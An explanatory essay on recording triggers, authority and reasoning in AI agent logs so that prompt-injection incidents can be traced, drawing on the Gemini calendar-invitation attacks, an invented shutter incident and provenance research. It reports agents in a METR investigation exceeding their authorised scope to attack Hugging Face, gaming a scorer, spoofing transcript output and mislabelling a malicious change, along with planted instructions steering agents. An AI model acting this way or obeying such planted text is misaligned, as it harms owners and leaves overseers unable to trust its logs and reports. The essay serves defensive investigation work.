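# Recording why an AI agent acted, so that its actions can be traced after a prompt injection

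## What an action log has to explain after a prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools by software that carries out what the model proposes. The tools may let it read a calendar, move the shutters of a house, run commands on a computer or send a message to somebody's phone. The software keeps an action log, which lists what the agent did and when. Owners and investigators turn to the log when something has gone wrong, such as an indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email, an invitation or a web page, the agent reads them during its ordinary work, and they steer what it does next. The investigator then has to find out what caused each action. That is harder when the agent acts on its own schedule, because there may be no request to start from.

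### How an agent comes to follow a stranger's text

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its only input is its context, which contains instructions from the developer and the owner, the conversation so far, any files the software has inserted, and the results of earlier tool calls. The model cannot open a shutter by itself, but it can write a tool call, a short piece of output in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its settings (shutters, living room, open). The surrounding software recognises the format, performs the operation, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it. A run is all the activity from the event that starts it, called the trigger, to its last action.

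Suppose the owner asks for the day's appointments. The model writes a call to the calendar tool, the software fetches the events and puts their titles into the context, and the model writes a summary. Other people wrote some of those titles, so a stranger's words are now in the same text as the owner's question, and the model computes its next output from all of it.

A well-built database program avoids this difficulty by taking commands and data through separate channels, so that a customer's name cannot turn into an instruction, but a language model takes both through one channel. Developers put markers around inserted text and train models to give it less weight. However, an attacker can imitate a marker, and training only makes the model less likely to follow planted text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, a short blog post, the security writer Bruce Schneier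 (2025) asserts, without arguing it at length, that current systems have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data" and that nobody can block such attacks as a class. His claim is about the model. The software around the model can still refuse a tool call or hold it until the owner approves, and the log matters most when that software let the call through.

### What an agent does unasked, and why

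Home control, commands on the host computer (the machine that runs the agent's software) and notifications leave different traces. Opening a shutter changes the house, and anyone at home may notice. A command on the host computer can copy or alter files without any visible sign. A notification changes only what the owner believes, and it may be the only account of the other actions that the owner reads.

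OpenClaw, an agent program that people can install on their own computer and talk to through chat services such as Telegram, can do all of this if the owner connects the right devices. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists tools for reading, writing and editing files and running commands as always available, subject to any policy the owner has set. OpenClaw also does many things without a new request, and its documentation is unusually explicit about how.

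Much of that unasked work follows standing orders, which are lasting written instructions that let the agent act in stated circumstances without anyone asking again. According to OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, each one should set out what the agent may do, when it should do it, which steps need a person's approval first, and when it should stop and ask for help. In one example from the documentation, on household or business finances, the agent processes each new file of transactions as it appears, alerts the owner at once to any single item above $500, and needs the owner's approval for anything it recommends.

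The standing orders are in a plain text file in the agent's workspace, usually named AGENTS.md, which the software inserts into the context of every session. A separate scheduled job determines when the agent carries them out. OpenClaw advises owners to have the job's message refer to the order ("execute daily inbox triage per standing orders") rather than repeat its contents. Anyone who later reads only the job will find that reference, and will need the file as it was when the job ran to learn what the agent was told to do.

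The agent itself can change that file. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an academic group's account of the agents it runs on OpenClaw, notes that an agent can read, edit and extend any of the text files that shape its behaviour. So finding an order in the file is weak evidence that the owner put it there.

Sometimes no order covers an action, and it comes from the model's own reasoning during the run, its deliberation. This can happen in the periodic turn that OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes, in which the model looks for anything that needs attention, by default every 30 minutes. The software sends the prompt for that turn as a user message, with a marker in the transcript to distinguish it from other kinds of wake-up. A log that dropped the marker would make it look as if a user wrote to the agent twice an hour. OpenClaw has since made the heartbeat one of its ordinary scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's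 *Heartbeat migration* explains that a new installation gets a job named "Proactive check", normally at the same interval. The standard heartbeat prompt told the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and to stay silent if nothing needed attention. An owner who writes a broader prompt leaves more for the model to decide. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a similar way to schedule prompts for its coding agent, Claude Code.

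The remaining cause is a pattern, meaning a regularity that the agent has learned from past events and acts on, such as lights going off at eleven. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has had a feature of this sort, called Hunches, since 2018. At first it only made suggestions. If someone said goodnight with a lamp still on, Alexa offered to turn it off and waited for the person to agree. TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands* reported that users could later make the actions automatic, based on their previous requests and behaviour. Amazon's help pages still described the feature in May 2026. Hunches is on by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*, which gives the example of lights that switch while the owner is away or asleep. Users have to enable automatic action separately, and Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take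 Action on Hunches* shows them choosing the kinds of device to which it applies.

OpenClaw, by contrast, has no engine for detecting repeated requests, as its *How automations work* explains. When a user asks for much the same job several times, the model may recognise the repeat from the conversation and offer to schedule it. It restates the timing and the task in plain words, and creates the job only after the user confirms. An earlier experiment, which inferred follow-ups from conversations, ended with version 2026.8.1, according to OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide*. A confirmed job gives an investigator a description of the task and a point at which the user agreed to it, whereas an action based on automatic inference may rest only on a general setting that someone switched on long before.

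### The invitation that waited for "thanks"

The attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) show how badly a simple log can mislead. They targeted three live assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. The researchers confined the damage to their own accounts. In their scenarios, the attacker needs a laptop and the victim's email address, but no special knowledge of machine learning. He sends an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document with instructions in its title or subject line, then waits for the victim to ask Gemini about emails, meetings or files.

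The paper sets out 14 attack scenarios in five classes.

| Class | What the planted text does | Outcomes in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Steers a single conversation | Abusive speech, promotion of an investment, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gets itself into saved information that later conversations load | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Turns the calendar agent's own tools against the user | Deleting or adding events |
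| Automatic agent invocation | Enters through one agent and sets off another | Opening windows, starting a boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other applications on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video by Zoom, leaking meeting titles or email subjects, a worm |

Eleven of the 14 scenarios rest on experiments that the paper describes. Nassi and colleagues argue that the techniques they had shown would extend to phishing and the worm. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They scored every scenario for likelihood and impact on a scale adapted from car security. They report that 73 per cent of the threats are at high to critical risk, but their own list puts ten of the 14 in that range, or 71 per cent. The scores are the researchers' judgements and do not measure how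 often an attack succeeds.

Gemini divides its work between an orchestrator, the model that talks to the user and plans, and specialised agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, and each agent returns its output but not its working context. These rules were meant to stop one compromised agent from triggering another. In the attack on the windows, the researchers put their text in the title of a meeting. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the titles, including the planted one, to the orchestrator's context. The planted text was an instruction to wait until the user typed a common courtesy such as "thanks" or "great", and then have Google Home open the window. The user said thank you, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, and the window opened. Variants of the title started the boiler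 and turned on the lights.

The injection point is the step at which planted text enters the agent's context. Here, that was when the agent read the calendar, one turn before anything visible happened. Even Nassi and colleagues, describing the attack on the home appliances, write that the injection occurred when the user thanked Gemini, though the calendar event's title had already reached the orchestrator by then.

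One of the data thefts was more complicated, because a single action depended on two planted invitations, the user's own calendar and the user saying thanks. Text in one invitation made Gemini add a web address to its calendar summary, with the names of the user's meetings written into the address. The other invitation contained an instruction to open that address when the user said thanks. The phone's browser then made the request, which sent the names of six meetings to the attacker's server.

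The attack could fail, because the owner's settings determine whether an invitation appears in the calendar without being accepted, and a cautious setting can keep out invitations from strangers. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, divides such attacks into stages like those of conventional malware. It classifies the calendar entry as a means of persistence because any later question about events may bring the text back into the context, though it adds that activation is not guaranteed.

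The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences, met them by video on 6 March, and supplied a statement for the paper in June. It had extended the confirmations that users must give before sensitive operations, tightened its handling of suspicious links and improved the classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google said it had rerun the original prompts, and many variations on them, in internal tests, but the statement came with no outside test of the repaired system. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", which seems inconsistent with the videos the researchers had sent it. The experiments describe Gemini as it was in early 2025 and do not show that the same titles would work now.

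A press account, TechRadar's *Not so smart anymore*, remarked that the delay helped to confuse the source of the actions. A log that paired each action with the latest message would add to this confusion. It would show the user's "thanks" followed by the command to Google Home, and a reader would conclude that the user had opened the window. The pairing would be partly correct, since the window would have stayed shut at that moment without the thanks, but the user did not ask for it to be opened.

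### Trigger, authority and influence

An investigator needs to know what triggered the run, what authority permitted the action, and what content influenced it. Treating these three questions as one causes trouble. Authority means a request, a standing order or an approval. Content influenced the action if it affected what the agent did, whether or not it had the authority to direct the agent.

In the Gemini case, the user's "thanks" triggered the opening of the window, and a meeting title written by an outsider influenced the assistant to open it. The user had not authorized this. They had asked to hear about appointments and had earlier connected Google Home to the assistant. That connection made it possible for the assistant to open the window, but it was not a request to do so. If there had been a confirmation step of the kind Google added, and the user had approved "open the window",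 the action would have had some authority, provided that the dialogue accurately described what was about to happen.

An action's trigger, authority and influence don't always share a source in harmless cases either. OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe a watcher that starts a restricted agent when new mail arrives from an approved and authenticated sender. The agent can read the message but cannot send or change mail. Someone outside the household supplies the trigger, and the owner, who set up the watcher, supplies the authority. The message influences the agent's report, as it should, because a summary that didn't depend on the email would be useless.

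The same release separates authority from timing in another way. Scheduled jobs that run through OpenAI's coding agent Codex can keep the tool access they had when the owner created or reauthorised them. OpenClaw treats that access as a ceiling and checks it against current policy at every run. An investigator could learn from such a record which tools a job was entitled to use, but not whose instruction it was following when it used them, because an intruder who stays within the ceiling also passes the check.

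### An invented incident

The following incident is fictional. A household's agent can move the shutters, run commands on the home computer and send notifications to the owner's phone. On Monday at 08:00, it reads the calendar to prepare its regular weekday morning briefing. One entry is an invitation from an outsider, with instructions hidden in its text. The agent follows them and writes a new standing order into its workspace file. The briefing looks normal, and nothing happens for three days.

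On Thursday at 11:00, a scheduled job starts a run. The owner created the job months ago, with a message telling the agent to carry out any household orders that are due. The agent finds the planted order in the file. It opens the shutters, copies the household's occupancy history (the sensor record of when anyone was at home) to a shared folder, and sends the notification "routine airing complete".

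Nobody had to say thanks. Nassi and colleagues expected attacks to move in this direction, and warned of a variant aimed at systems that run a model automatically whenever data arrives. The ordinary log for Thursday has three lines:

```
Thu 11:00:04  shutters   open, all rooms                           OK
Thu 11:00:09  command    copy occupancy history to shared folder   OK
Thu 11:00:12  notify     "routine airing complete"                 OK
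```

Every line in the log is accurate, but together the lines are consistent with several explanations. The owner may have left an instruction in the spring to air the house and forgotten it. The agent may have learned that the household opens its shutters late in the morning. The model may have inferred from a humidity reading that the rooms needed air. Or an outsider may have planted instructions that caused all of these actions. Copying the occupancy history looks suspicious because airing a house shouldn't require it, but agents also copy files for backups, and the log line doesn't show who can open the folder.

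The log also doesn't show what triggered Thursday's run. The time is so close to the hour that it suggests a timer, but no job is listed, and no entry links the run to Monday's events. The complete context of the run would contain the owner's scheduled message and an order in the owner's own file, but perhaps nothing from the invitation. An investigator who read it would naturally conclude that the owner had authorised everything, because the order appears to carry the owner's authority. In the Gemini case, a careless log makes the user look responsible because the user supplied the trigger.

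Nassi and colleagues recommend that assistants tell users about every operation they have performed, so that users can respond to the effects of an attack. That is sound advice when the software generates the notice from what it actually did. In this incident, however, the agent wrote the notice while following the planted order. It mentioned the airing, called it routine and left out the copy, so an owner who read the notice would have no reason to open the log.

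There are four views of what the log should have recorded, and one log can combine them. The first is that it should record the event that started each run, which would at least put a named job beside the three lines. The second is that it should keep the agent's reasoning, which might show why airing came to include copying a file. The third is that it should record the inputs behind each action, so that an investigator can trace the copy command back to the order and the order back to the invitation. The fourth is that it should preserve enough raw material to reconstruct the cause later, such as the full contexts and the earlier versions of the workspace file.

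## Recording the event that started each run

On the first view, the software around the model should attach to every action an identifier of the event that started the run. Timestamps are a poor substitute. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a smart-home log in which a sensor detects motion at 11:13, the front door unlocks at 11:13 and a light comes on at 11:14. Either the motion or the unlocking could have triggered the light, and more precise timestamps would not show which one did. If the light's log entry included a reference to the motion sensor, a reader could tell that the motion triggered it.

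The strength of such a stamp is that ordinary code writes it. The software has to react to a timer or a message before it can call the model at all, so it already knows what started the run. Copying a short identifier into each later entry costs a few bytes and takes no judgement. The model neither writes the identifier nor needs to see it. Text planted in an email may therefore change what the agent does, and what it gives as its reasons, but the trigger on record stays the same. (An intruder who can run commands on the host computer may be able to alter the log itself, which is a separate problem.)

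### The context object in Home Assistant

Home Assistant, an open-source program that controls the devices in a house, already works this way. It has automations, which are rules that carry out set actions when something happens. Whenever a person or an automation changes something, the program creates a context and attaches it to all the events and state changes that result. A context has three fields:

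- `id` is the unique identifier of the context.
- `user_id` identifies the user who started the change, if the program knows of one.
- `parent_id` is the `id` of the context that caused this one, if there is one.

The documentation's example begins when a resident, Paulus, comes home. The table below traces the example using short invented identifiers, but real ones are 26 characters long.

| What happens | `id` | `user_id` | `parent_id` |
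|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker for Paulus's phone changes from "not home" to "home" | A1 | empty | empty |
| The automation "Paulus is home" starts | B2 | empty | A1 |
| The automation calls the action that turns on a light | B2 | empty | A1 |
| The living-room light changes to "on" | B2 | empty | A1 |

An investigator starts with the change to the light. Its context has the `id` B2 and no user, so the record does not attribute the change to anyone using the app. The investigator then searches for other events with the same `id` and finds the start of the automation. According to Home Assistant's *Events*, that event gives the automation's name and may also include a description of the trigger and a number for finding a detailed trace of the run. The `parent_id`, A1, identifies the change in the phone's location. That event has no parent, so the search ends there.

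Longer chains work the same way. Suppose the automation also disarms the alarm, and this change starts another automation, which notifies the owner. The notification would have a new context, C3, whose parent is B2, so the investigator would take one more step to reach Paulus's arrival. Because the `id` changes at each automation, Home Assistant's *State and state object* advises readers to follow the `parent_id` rather than compare only the `id`.

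Home Assistant stores the three context identifiers as columns in each event or state row, not in a separate table of contexts, and supplies database queries for reading them. Finding a parent therefore means searching the stored rows, which works only while the older row still exists. Automations have no built-in way to make this search. An automation can easily notify the owner that the alarm is off, but adding that this happened because Paulus came home takes extra work.

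### Why an automation gets a new context

Home Assistant avoids having the light inherit A1 from the phone, even though this would shorten the chain, because it also uses the `user_id` to decide who may see and change things in the house.

For example, a child's account might be allowed to switch the hall lamp but not change the heating, while an automation turns up the heating whenever the lamp comes on. If the automation inherited the child's context, the program might check the heating command against the child's permissions and refuse it. With a new context, the automation runs independently of those permissions, and the `parent_id` still shows that the child's tap triggered it.

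This builds the distinction between trigger and authority into a data format. However, the context does not identify who authorised the automation, so an investigator would have to find out who wrote the rule and whether anyone had changed it since.

### Empty parents

Some triggers create no context, according to Home Assistant. In June 2023, a user described this problem in a forum thread, *Context.parent_id*. His automation had two triggers, a change in a sensor and a timer that fired at a set interval. The resulting change had a `parent_id` when the sensor started the automation, but the field was empty when the timer did. According to the thread, Home Assistant does not register the timer's firing as an event in its database, so there is nothing for the `parent_id` to refer to.

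The user was trying to detect when somebody had operated a light by hand. His rule treated a change with neither a `user_id` nor a `parent_id` as one that came from outside Home Assistant, such as the press of a wall switch. Changes made by the timer-driven automation also had neither ID. He worked around the problem by triggering the automation from a dummy sensor that flipped every 30 seconds instead of from the timer, and the `parent_id` then appeared.

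Another participant objected that he was looking in the wrong place, because the timer-driven automation has its own record. The objection is fair for an investigator with database access, who can still match the light's `id` to the event that records the automation's start. But an empty `parent_id` is still ambiguous, because it can mean either that the chain has reached its beginning or that a link is missing.

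The gap would matter more in an agent's log, because timers start much of the work an agent does without being asked. Each time a timer fires, the software should write an event with its own identifier and the name of the job, and the run's record should refer to that event. If the software can't determine what started a run, it should write "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank.

### An agent that appears as its owner

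A language model can act through Home Assistant from inside the program or from outside it. A model inside the program uses an LLM API, which is the term in Home Assistant's *LLM* for a set of tools that the model can call to control devices or answer questions about the home. According to a 2025 copy of Home Assistant's developer documentation, the information accompanying each tool call includes the context of the conversation, the agent's software platform, the text that initiated the call and the device on which the user began the conversation. A copy from August 2026 adds a unique identifier for each tool call.

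These details would help an investigator, but the standard event for an action has no field for most of them. It records the action, its settings and a context. If the tool passes on the conversation's context, an action the user requested and one caused by planted text in the same conversation will both be traced back to the user who was speaking.

An agent running outside Home Assistant, such as one on OpenClaw, can connect with a long-lived access token, a secret string used in place of a password. Users create these tokens on their profile page, and each is valid for ten years. Hassette's *Creating a Home Assistant Token*, a guide for users of a separate automation program, explains that a token belongs to the user's account and has the same permissions. Actions taken with it should therefore appear under that user's `user_id`. If the owner created the token, the log will not show whether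 the agent opened the shutters or the owner opened them in the app.

Hassette advises giving each program its own token, so that the owner can revoke one without disturbing the others. This helps to cut off a compromised agent but does little for attribution, because the context's three fields include neither the token nor the client name that Home Assistant records when it creates the token ("GPS Logger" in its example). Events also have an `origin` field, which distinguishes those that come in through the programming interface from all others but doesn't identify the client.

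A separate user account for the agent is better, because it gives the agent its own `user_id`. But Home Assistant would record all the agent's actions under that user, probably with no parent, whether the owner asked for them in a chat, a standing order called for them, or the model generated them during a periodic check. The agent's own software therefore has to give each run an identifier, record what triggered it, and note which entries in Home Assistant's log belong to that run.

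### Tracing break-ins through files

Security researchers were tracing links of this kind backwards long before language models were connected to homes. BackTracker, a 2003 tool described at length in *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005), starts from one sign of a break-in, such as an altered file, and finds the events that could have led to it. While the computer runs, BackTracker logs events through which one thing affects another, such as a program starting a second program, reading or writing a file, or receiving data from the network. After the break-in, an analysis program reads the log from the latest entry to the earliest and builds a graph.

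The analysis uses the order of events to keep the graph small. Suppose that file X has the wrong contents at time 10. Program C wrote to X at time 6, so C goes into the graph, and only things that could have affected C before time 6 matter. C read file 1 at time 5, and program B had written file 1 at time 1, so file 1 and B go in too. The analysis leaves out file 2 because C read it at time 7, after writing to X.

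King and Chen tried the tool on a honeypot, a machine that they deliberately left open to attack. They analysed three real attacks and a more complicated one that they carried out themselves while the machine was busy.

| Attack | Events in the log | Events in the graph | Events after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| bind | 1,204,166 (one log for bind and ptrace) | 9,825 | 28 |
| ptrace | same log as bind | 2,635 | 25 |
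| openssl-too | 382,955 | 2,414 | 41 |
| The researchers' own | 55,894,869 | 3,387 | 81 |

The filters removed files that programs had read but not written, a few system files that connect almost everything, and small helper programs. King and Chen acknowledge that ignoring particular files can hide a real link. They measured no slowdown during the real attacks, when the machine was idle for long periods. In their own attack, logging slowed the machine by 9 per cent and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day. Analysing that attack first took three hours, and moving the records into a database cut the time to 26 seconds.

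In the bind attack, the intruder left a program on the machine. One of the researchers later ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced several system programs, including the one that handles logins. A log that recorded only who started the program would have pointed to the researcher. BackTracker also traced the program's file to the intruder who had written it.

The sample was small, all three real intruders came in through the same web server, and the researchers judged for themselves how useful the graphs were. They also describe how an intruder can defeat the method by stealing a password, sending it to himself and logging in with it later. BackTracker can trace the damage to the later login but cannot connect that login to the theft, because the link between them is in the intruder's memory.

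### Tracing a door that opened by itself

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to smart homes with ProvThings, which they built for Samsung's SmartThings platform. They inserted recording instructions into the source code of home-automation apps and of the programs that represent devices. To keep the record small, they tracked only what was relevant to sensitive operations, such as unlocking a door or sending a text message, and the sensitive data those operations used.

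The researchers wrote apps to reproduce 26 attacks, drawn mainly from earlier work. Two of the researchers read the code and worked out what graph each attack should produce, and ProvThings produced that graph every time. This is good evidence that the tool misses nothing in attack code that its makers understand, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar incidents, especially as one of the two had written the attacks.

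Across 236 apps in a simulator, recording increased the time between an event and the response by an average of 20.6 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 5 per cent comes from two tests with physical devices. The records took up about 260 kilobytes a day for a home with 500 daily events. Wang and colleagues assume that the devices and the SmartThings cloud can be trusted, but a compromised device could send false messages that make the graph wrong.

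One of their invented scenarios involves a customer named Alice, who comes home to find her front door open and some belongings gone. The app that should have locked the door contained hostile code. A query that works backwards from the unlock command finds two lines of descent:

- Everyone left, another app set the home to "away", the locking app responded by setting a timer, and the timer started the hostile function.
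- The word "unlock", which determined what the function did, came from a stored variable that the app had filled weeks earlier with a reply from the attacker's website.

A chain of parent identifiers would trace the departure, the change of mode and the timer, which were all real events and not hostile. The attacker's involvement appears only in the history of the stored word. ProvThings could trace that history because it tracked data as well as triggers.

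### What the agent read after it woke

With trigger stamps, the log of Thursday's shutter incident would have two more entries, and every action would have a parent:

```
id   parent  time          entry
e1   none    Thu 11:00:00  timer: job "household orders"
r1   e1      Thu 11:00:01  agent run started
a1   r1      Thu 11:00:04  shutters: open, all rooms
a2   r1      Thu 11:00:09  command: copy occupancy history to shared folder
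a3   r1      Thu 11:00:12  notify: "routine airing complete"
```

This improves on the three bare lines because the investigator now knows that a scheduled job started the run, rather than a fresh request, a sensor reading or a detected habit. The investigator can use the job's name to find its message, which refers to the household orders.

The stamp does not show why the agent copied the occupancy history. In an ordinary Home Assistant automation, the owner has written the actions in advance, so the trigger and the rule together explain most of what follows. An agent chooses its actions after the trigger, based on what it reads then, so the same job at the same hour might open the shutters, send a reminder or do nothing. In the Gemini demonstration, an accurate stamp would have identified only the user's "thanks" as the trigger.

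Here the chain ends at a job that the owner created, which makes the planted order look more legitimate than it is. Monday's change to the workspace file has a separate chain, which ends at the timer for the morning briefing and shares no event with the first. A tool like BackTracker could join the two chains through the file, since one run wrote it and the other read it. But BackTracker treats each program as a whole, so it would count everything the agent's software had read before changing the file as a possible cause. The graph would include the invitation, along with every other appointment the agent had read that morning.

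## Recording the agent's reasoning

On the second view, the log should also keep the agent's reasoning before it acts. If the software had saved Monday's reasoning, the investigator might find a sentence such as "the invitation asks me to add a weekly airing to the household orders", followed by the change to the file. That would single out the invitation from the other appointments.

The best argument for saving deliberation is that two runs can have the same trigger, inputs and actions even though the agent understood its instructions differently. If the agent mistook the invitation's text for a note from the owner, clearer labels on calendar entries might prevent a repeat. If it recognised that a stranger had written the text and complied anyway, better labels would do little, and the owner would need a rule that blocks such changes. Deliberation can also preserve the options that the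 agent rejected. For example, the action record alone doesn't show whether the agent considered asking the owner and decided against it.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a second model reads the agent's reasoning and tool call from one turn after an injection has become visible, and assigns the run one of three labels. "No deliberation" means that the agent never considers an injection, an untrusted source or a conflict with the original task in its reasoning. "Recognition but no reaction" means that the agent notes the danger in its reasoning but does not successfully defend against it. "No failure" means that the agent explicitly decides against the injected goal and does nothing to advance it. The tool calls can be identical under the first two labels, so an investigator with only an action log could not tell them apart.

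### Three kinds of recorded reason

A log may contain three different things that a reader would call the agent's reason. The table gives an invented example of each for Thursday's copy of the occupancy history.

| Record | When the model writes it | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Before the tool call | "The household orders list an airing today, including a copy of the occupancy history. I'll do each step." | What the model had noticed before it acted |
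| Reason in the tool call | As part of the call | "Scheduled airing, per household orders" | What the agent gave as its reason for this action at the time |
| Explanation on request | After the action, when somebody asks | "I copied the history so that future airings can happen while you're out." | How the model accounts for the action now |

The model's reasoning is already in its context when it writes the tool call. The reasoning can therefore influence the action, but the fact that it came first doesn't prove that it did.

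Developers can add a required field to each tool where the model gives its reason for the call. The software then stores the reason with the exact action, so nobody has to search pages of deliberation for it. The order of the fields matters, because a model that writes the command first has already settled on it by the time it writes the reason. An attacker can also dictate the wording of the reason, just as the planted order dictated "routine airing complete".

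When an investigator asks an agent to explain an earlier action, the model generates a new answer. It keeps no private memory of how it chose the action, so it composes an explanation that fits whatever remains in its context. In the table, the explanation includes a benefit that was not in the order. Planted text that is still in the context can influence the explanation too. The explanation may still be useful, because it can suggest a file or message for the investigator to check.

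### What a home system can store

If the owner runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on a machine at home, the software receives everything the model writes and can save all of its reasoning. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider decides whether to send the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, and this can vary with the model and the settings.

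Companies have commercial reasons to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices, where they read unredacted reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the researchers had to paraphrase others.

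A summary of the agent's reasoning is useful if it mentions the invitation, but it could leave out a passing mention. An investigator can therefore conclude even less from the invitation's absence in a summary than from its absence in the full reasoning. The log should show whether it holds the full reasoning or a summary, and should say "not returned" where the provider sent nothing. Otherwise a reader could take an empty field to mean that the agent acted without deliberating. If a home system receives no reasoning, a reason in the tool call may be the only one it can record at the time of the action.

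### Reading motives in the Hugging Face incident

METR was investigating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

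The agents in this case were trying to cheat on their tasks, many of which were impossible as given. This was not a prompt injection, because no outsider had planted instructions for them to read. Messages from other agents did influence them, though, and METR notes that they may have taken some of these as instructions. The case is relevant because the investigators could compare the agents' actions with what the agents had written beforehand.

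Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one, which they found for 93. There was too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The agents' analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI.

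The agents' reasoning indicates that they attacked the site holding test data to find out how a scorer worked, although the attack itself looked like an attempt to get the answers. In an ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves it has broken in. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the computed flags. The agents also expressed their belief about the scorer in messages on the board, so the investigators did not have to rely on the reasoning alone.

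METR's analysis agents also tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. They tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other runs for about 30 per cent. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and its researchers had no time to check the tags in detail.

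Some of the reasoning was about what the agents were authorised to do. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, though it scanned just 10 to 30 transcripts. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. An investigator can tell from the quoted passages, but not from the commands alone, that these agents noticed the limit before they crossed it.

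METR was less sure of its conclusions than it would have been in a simpler case, largely because it relied on AI agents to read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, labelled "isolated diagnostics", to a private Hugging Face repository. The analysis did not plainly call this deception. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no instance of its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have caught one. The label also shows the danger of trusting a reason attached to an action, since anyone who read only the label would have taken the change for a routine test.

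In another case, an agent's reasoning revealed that the record of its action was false. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to replace a command's output. METR found at least 96 transcripts with such tampering, all in small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST", and in the reasoning that follows, the agent celebrates that the trick worked.

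METR looked for evidence that agents manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. At least one agent seemed to assume that nobody would record its thoughts. An agent that expected an investigator to read its reasoning might write it differently. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### How often models mention what changed their answers

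A model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its output, even without any intent to mislead. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it accurately reports those influences. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions that pointed to a particular answer. In cases where a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

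Those figures describe models from early 2025. Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, several of them newer, with 498 questions from two standard tests. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. The five types of hint that added text produced 10,276 such cases. Young left the sixth type out of the comparison because it only reordered the options. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint in 7,161 of the cases, or 69.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

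Young also tried a looser method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Judge model | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gave this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
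| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's row, nearly all the reasoning acknowledged the professor by the keyword method, but the judge found that only about half of it relied on him. This matters to investigators because an agent's reasoning could likewise mention an invitation in passing and then give another reason for the action.

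The newer figures don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test against 39 per cent in Anthropic's, but Young points out that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Model size made little difference to the results. Some apparent omissions may also be chance, since a model could switch to the suggested answer for an unrelated reason and have no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

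A home system that stores only the agent's final message would lose much more. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of Young's cases, and in their visible answers in about 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The prompt asked the models to choose an answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so the experiment does not support Young's conclusion that models suppress the information.

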